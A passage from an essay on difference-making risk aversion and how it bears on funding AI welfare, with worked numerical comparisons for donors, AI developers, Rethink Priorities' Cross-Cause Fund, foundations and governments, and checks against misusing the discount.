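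The same effect occurs with a health gift that does 10 units of good for certain and an AI gift with a 10 percent chance of doing 100. Suppose the donor values a difference d at 1 − e<sup>−d/50</sup>, so that each additional unit of gain matters less and each additional unit of loss matters more.

| | If AI systems are welfare subjects (10%) | If they are not (90%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gift compared with health gift | +90 | −10 | −0.12 |
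| Health gift compared with AI gift | −90 | +10 | −0.34 |

The AI gift ranks higher, even though the two are equal on average. It would still rank higher if its possible gain were only 80 units, for an average of 8 units against 10. Someone who adopted the preference to justify not funding AI welfare would then have to fund it when a risk-neutral person would not.

St Jules guesses that the risky option wins with any increasing concave function. This is too strong, because a function that counts every loss double is increasing and concave but gives a tie. With risk weighting, the result depends on how risk-averse the donor is. A donor who answers 5 percent scores the AI gift at −7.1 against the health gift and the health gift at −4.9 against the AI gift, so she gives to health. With p², the two gifts tie at −9. With p³, which represents even greater aversion to risk, the AI gift wins by −9.9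 to −17.1, so the most risk-averse donors choose the gift that is less likely to succeed.

Most of these methods also let an irrelevant option affect the choice. Whether the donor prefers health to AI may depend on whether a third charity is available, or on whether she counts giving by card and giving by cheque as two options. St Jules finds this tolerable where there is a good explanation, but he offers one for only some of the methods.

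None of the repairs gives the donor everything she wants. The S-shaped curve supports a real discount but makes her careless about disasters. Sorting is consistent with what is better for the world, but the size of the discount then depends on facts about the rest of the universe. The other methods mostly remove the discount or reverse it. She could keep inaction as her baseline and accept the bias towards it, but then she has to apply that bias to the cataract charity too.

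### The same attitude in an AI company

The baseline matters even more for a company that creates AI systems. In a constructed case, deploying a new system has a 0.99 chance of doing 10 units of good. There is a 0.01 chance that the system can suffer, in which case deployment makes the world worse by 990 units. The baseline is the world where the company doesn't deploy the system, so both outcomes count as differences the company makes.

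The expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 990 = 0, which leaves a risk-neutral developer indifferent. A developer who uses p² gives the good result a weight of 0.99², or 0.9801, and scores deployment at

−990 + 0.9801 × 1,000 = −9.9.

This developer holds back, and would deploy only if the good result were worth more than about 20 units, twice its actual value. Developers who answer 5 and 3 percent also hold back, with scores of −5.3 and −3.1 respectively.

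If a safeguard would prevent the suffering completely, the developer who uses p² would give up as much as 19.9 units of good to have it rather than deploy without it, since it raises the score from −9.9 to as much as 10. A risk-neutral developer would give up 10. An outside donor who uses p² and treats the deployment as part of the baseline sees only a 1 percent chance of preventing 1,000 units of harm, which she scores at 0.1. The donor and the developer have the same attitude to risk and the same evidence, yet the developer values the safeguard about 200 times as highly. So a donor's reason for refusing to fund AI welfare work doesn't justify a developer in neglecting it.

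A company might reply that a competitor would release a similar system anyway. If that were certain, deployment would make no difference and would score zero. But if the chance is only 50%, and is the same whether or not the system can suffer, the developer who uses p² still scores deployment at −7.4. The reply works only if the company is nearly certain that a competitor would release a similar system, and the company has an obvious interest in believing that.

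Of the repairs, the S-shaped curve best preserves the donor's discount, but we should not want AI companies to adopt it. A developer who values differences at arctan(d/50) scores deployment at 0.18 and goes ahead. Because the curve is nearly flat for large losses, this developer would deploy however much the system might suffer.

### The preference as one view among several

Many donors are unsure whether they should care about the difference they personally make. A donor might think it 60 percent likely that she should maximise expected value and 40 percent likely that she should be risk averse about the difference she makes. She then needs a way to combine the two views.

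She could divide her budget in proportion to her confidence in each view and spend each part as that view recommends. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe this as intuitively attractive and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. Alternatively, she could maximise expected choiceworthiness by averaging each project's scores across the views, weighted by her confidence in each view, and giving everything to the project with the highest average. A cruder method is to follow only the view she finds most plausible.

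Suppose she has $1 million to give. The AI project has an expected difference of 100,000 units. The donor who answers 5 percent scores it at 29,000. The health charity is certain to do 40,000 units of good. For simplicity, assume that half the money does half as much good.

| Confidence in the difference-making view | Split in proportion | Highest average score | Most plausible view only |
|---|---|---|---|
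| 40% | $600,000 to AI, $400,000 to health | All to AI | All to AI |
| 80% | $200,000 to AI, $800,000 to health | All to AI | All to health |
| 90% | $100,000 to AI, $900,000 to health | All to health | All to health |

At 80 percent confidence in the difference-making view, she is fairly sure that she should give to health, but the average score still favors giving everything to AI. Choosing health would lose 60,000 units on the expected value view, while choosing AI would lose only 11,000 on the difference-making view. The average favors health only if her confidence in the difference-making view exceeds about 85 percent.

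Rethink Priorities gives a more extreme example, based on its own data, with a $10 million budget and two views. The first is risk neutral and values future generations. The second is the "upside skeptical" attitude, which nearly ignores the best few percent of results. With 20 percent confidence in the first view and 80 percent in the second, splitting the budget proportionally puts $2 million into preventing biological catastrophes and $8 million into global health. Maximising expected choiceworthiness puts all $10 million into preventing catastrophes, because the risk-neutral score is about 10<sup>31</sup> and global health scores about 20,000.

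The sceptical view can still determine where the money goes if the donor is confident enough in it, because on that view the biological fund does enormous harm on average, scoring about −5 × 10<sup>29</sup>. With the published scores, the whole budget switches to global health once confidence in the risk-neutral view falls below about 4.4 percent. A small change in confidence near that point can move all the money, whereas under a proportional split it would move only a little.

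Averaging also requires the scores to be on a common scale. If the difference-making view used square roots, the AI project would score 100 and the health charity 200. These scores would barely affect an average with the other view's scores of 100,000 and 40,000, so even a donor who was 99 percent confident in the square-root view would give everything to the AI project. That result comes only from the units, not from her values.

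Splitting avoids this problem, but it isn't the best use of the money on either view. In the first row of the table, the donor gives up 24,000 of the possible 100,000 units on the expected value view, and about 6,600 of the possible 40,000 on the other. The appeal of splitting is that she doesn't stake everything on a philosophical judgment she may have got wrong.

### What Rethink Priorities does

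Davis and Wildeford (2023), in *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*, argue for taking several theories of risky choice seriously because each leading theory violates some plausible principle. Maximising expected value can recommend spending everything on projects that will almost certainly fail, but the alternatives also have counterintuitive results, and the arguments between them depend on intuitions that are hard to settle. Davis and Wildeford think the other theories would stop mattering only if someone were perhaps more than 90 percent confident in one theory, or in a group of theories that recommend the same actions.

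They advise looking first for projects that do well under many theories, such as the campaigns for hens in Duffy's simulations. If there are none, they suggest dividing resources proportionally among the reasonable approaches. The 90 percent figure is a judgment and depends on how the theories are combined. In the table above, the required figure was about 85 percent under averaging, while following the most plausible view requires only a bare majority.

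The Portfolio Builder, an interactive tool from Rethink Priorities, includes risk-averse difference-making as one of several decision procedures. It can find the best portfolio under a chosen procedure or evaluate a fixed portfolio under each of them. A donor who is unsure about her attitude to risk can use the second option to see how much value she would lose by compromising if one view or another turned out to be right.

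The Cross-Cause Fund applies the same approach to real donations. When it launched in May 2026, its model combined 14 worldviews, each with its own moral weights and attitudes to the future and to risk. The model used eight risk profiles, some of which penalised a fund for the chance that it would do nothing or cause harm. The model scores every fund under every worldview, then distributes an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives more money.

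Nine methods for combining worldviews were available at the launch, and Rethink Priorities now uses six. It assigns a degree of confidence to each method and averages the allocations they recommend. The methods include maximising expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, which treats the worldviews as negotiators who must agree on how to divide the money. Rethink Priorities favors bargaining methods because they prevent one worldview with enormous scores from taking the whole budget. In *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, it argues that different methods produce very different recommendations even when they start from the same beliefs and facts.

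Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round. None of it went to AI welfare, which Rethink Priorities lists only as an area it may add in the longer term. The model has never scored AI welfare, so the lack of funding isn't evidence that the model discounts it heavily. To include it, Rethink Priorities would need cost-effectiveness estimates for AI welfare projects and, for each worldview, a probability that AI systems have moral status, as it already has for each kind of animal.

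Using the preference in this fund creates some tension. Rethink Priorities describes its aim as doing as much good as possible, as each worldview defines it, but Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with that aim. The tension is easiest to accept if these worldviews represent the possibility that Greaves and colleagues are wrong, or defensible attitudes that give similar advice. In either case, the worldviews should have limited weight.

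### Personal gifts, foundations and governments

A person giving away her own money has the most freedom to follow the preference, provided she is open about her reason. She gives up some of that freedom when she pools her money with others. Rethink Priorities says that a contribution to its fund becomes part of a "megadonor", because the best way to spend a large sum differs from the best way to spend a small one. Contributors will get reports on the fund's combined results, while donors with their own accounts are meant to get an estimate of what their own money did. Someone who cares mainly about her own difference may prefer her own account. If she joins the pool, it makes more sense to ask what the pool will achieve.

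A foundation's staff spend money on other people's behalf. A programme officer might find it discouraging to spend ten years on AI welfare and then learn that the systems never felt anything, but that is no reason for the foundation to avoid the field. The foundation could apply the discount if its founder or donors asked for reliable results, just as it could honour a request to fund only eye care. Without such an instruction, it should consider what its whole portfolio does for the beings it is meant to help.

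A foundation may have other reasons to avoid projects that could fail. If a failed AI welfare project would embarrass it and reduce future donations, the foundation should estimate that loss and subtract it from the project's expected value. It shouldn't also apply a difference-making discount for the same reason.

The preference is hardest to justify in a public body. Suppose a flood agency could build a barrier that has a 2 percent chance of preventing 1,000 units of damage, or do 10 units of good for certain by repairing roads. The barrier does 20 units of good on average, but an agency that answers 5 percent would score the barrier at 2.4 and repair the roads. Residents would rightly object if officials said that the flood probably wouldn't come and they wanted to be sure of achieving something. The residents care about their own safety, not the agency's record of success.

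"Doing nothing" is also an unclear baseline for a government. Letting companies deploy AI systems without any rules is a policy too, and the government is partly responsible for what follows. On that view, its position is more like the developer's than the donor's.

A government can still have good reasons to spend little on AI welfare. It has to justify its spending to citizens who disagree about AI consciousness, and a mistaken law could harm people and be hard to repeal. These reasons would apply even to a government with no aversion to risk.

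### Checks for misuse

Funders can easily misuse the discount by applying it only to AI. A funder who refuses an AI welfare grant because it is unlikely to make a difference should check whether she also discounts other projects she funds that have a low chance of success, such as medical research. If she doesn't, her objection to the grant must come from something else. Her other donations are a better test of consistency than whether she votes or wears a seatbelt, which people may do out of duty or habit.

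Another mistake is to count the same low probability twice. The earlier AI project has a 10 percent chance of doing 1,000,000 units of good. The donor who answers 5 percent gives that chance a decision weight of 0.029, so she should score the project at 29,000. But she might first multiply the benefit by 10 percent because AI systems may not matter, and then apply the decision weight to the resulting 100,000. Her score would then be 2,900, a tenth of what it should be.

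The double counting is harder to spot when the figures come from someone else, because an evaluator may already have lowered an estimate for speculative evidence. The Cross-Cause Fund now keeps distrust of extreme estimates separate from aversion to risk, so a user can see whether a worldview applies both. A donor who uses a published figure should check which adjustments it already includes before making her own.

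The discount factor of 0.29 comes only from the gift's 10 percent chance of success. The most serious misuse of the discount is to read it as a claim that AI welfare matters less, for example that an AI system's suffering counts for 29 percent of a human's.

The confusion can make a harmful act look better when risk aversion should make it look worse. Suppose an experiment on an AI system would do 50 units of good for people but cause 100 units of suffering if the system is a welfare subject, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is. The experiment's expected value is 40. If a laboratory treats 0.29 as the moral weight of AI suffering, it reduces the expected harm from 10 units to 2.9, and the experiment seems to be worth about 47. But the laboratory would be causing the suffering, so the suffering is part of the difference it makes. With the donor's attitude to risk, the experiment scores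 only 35.
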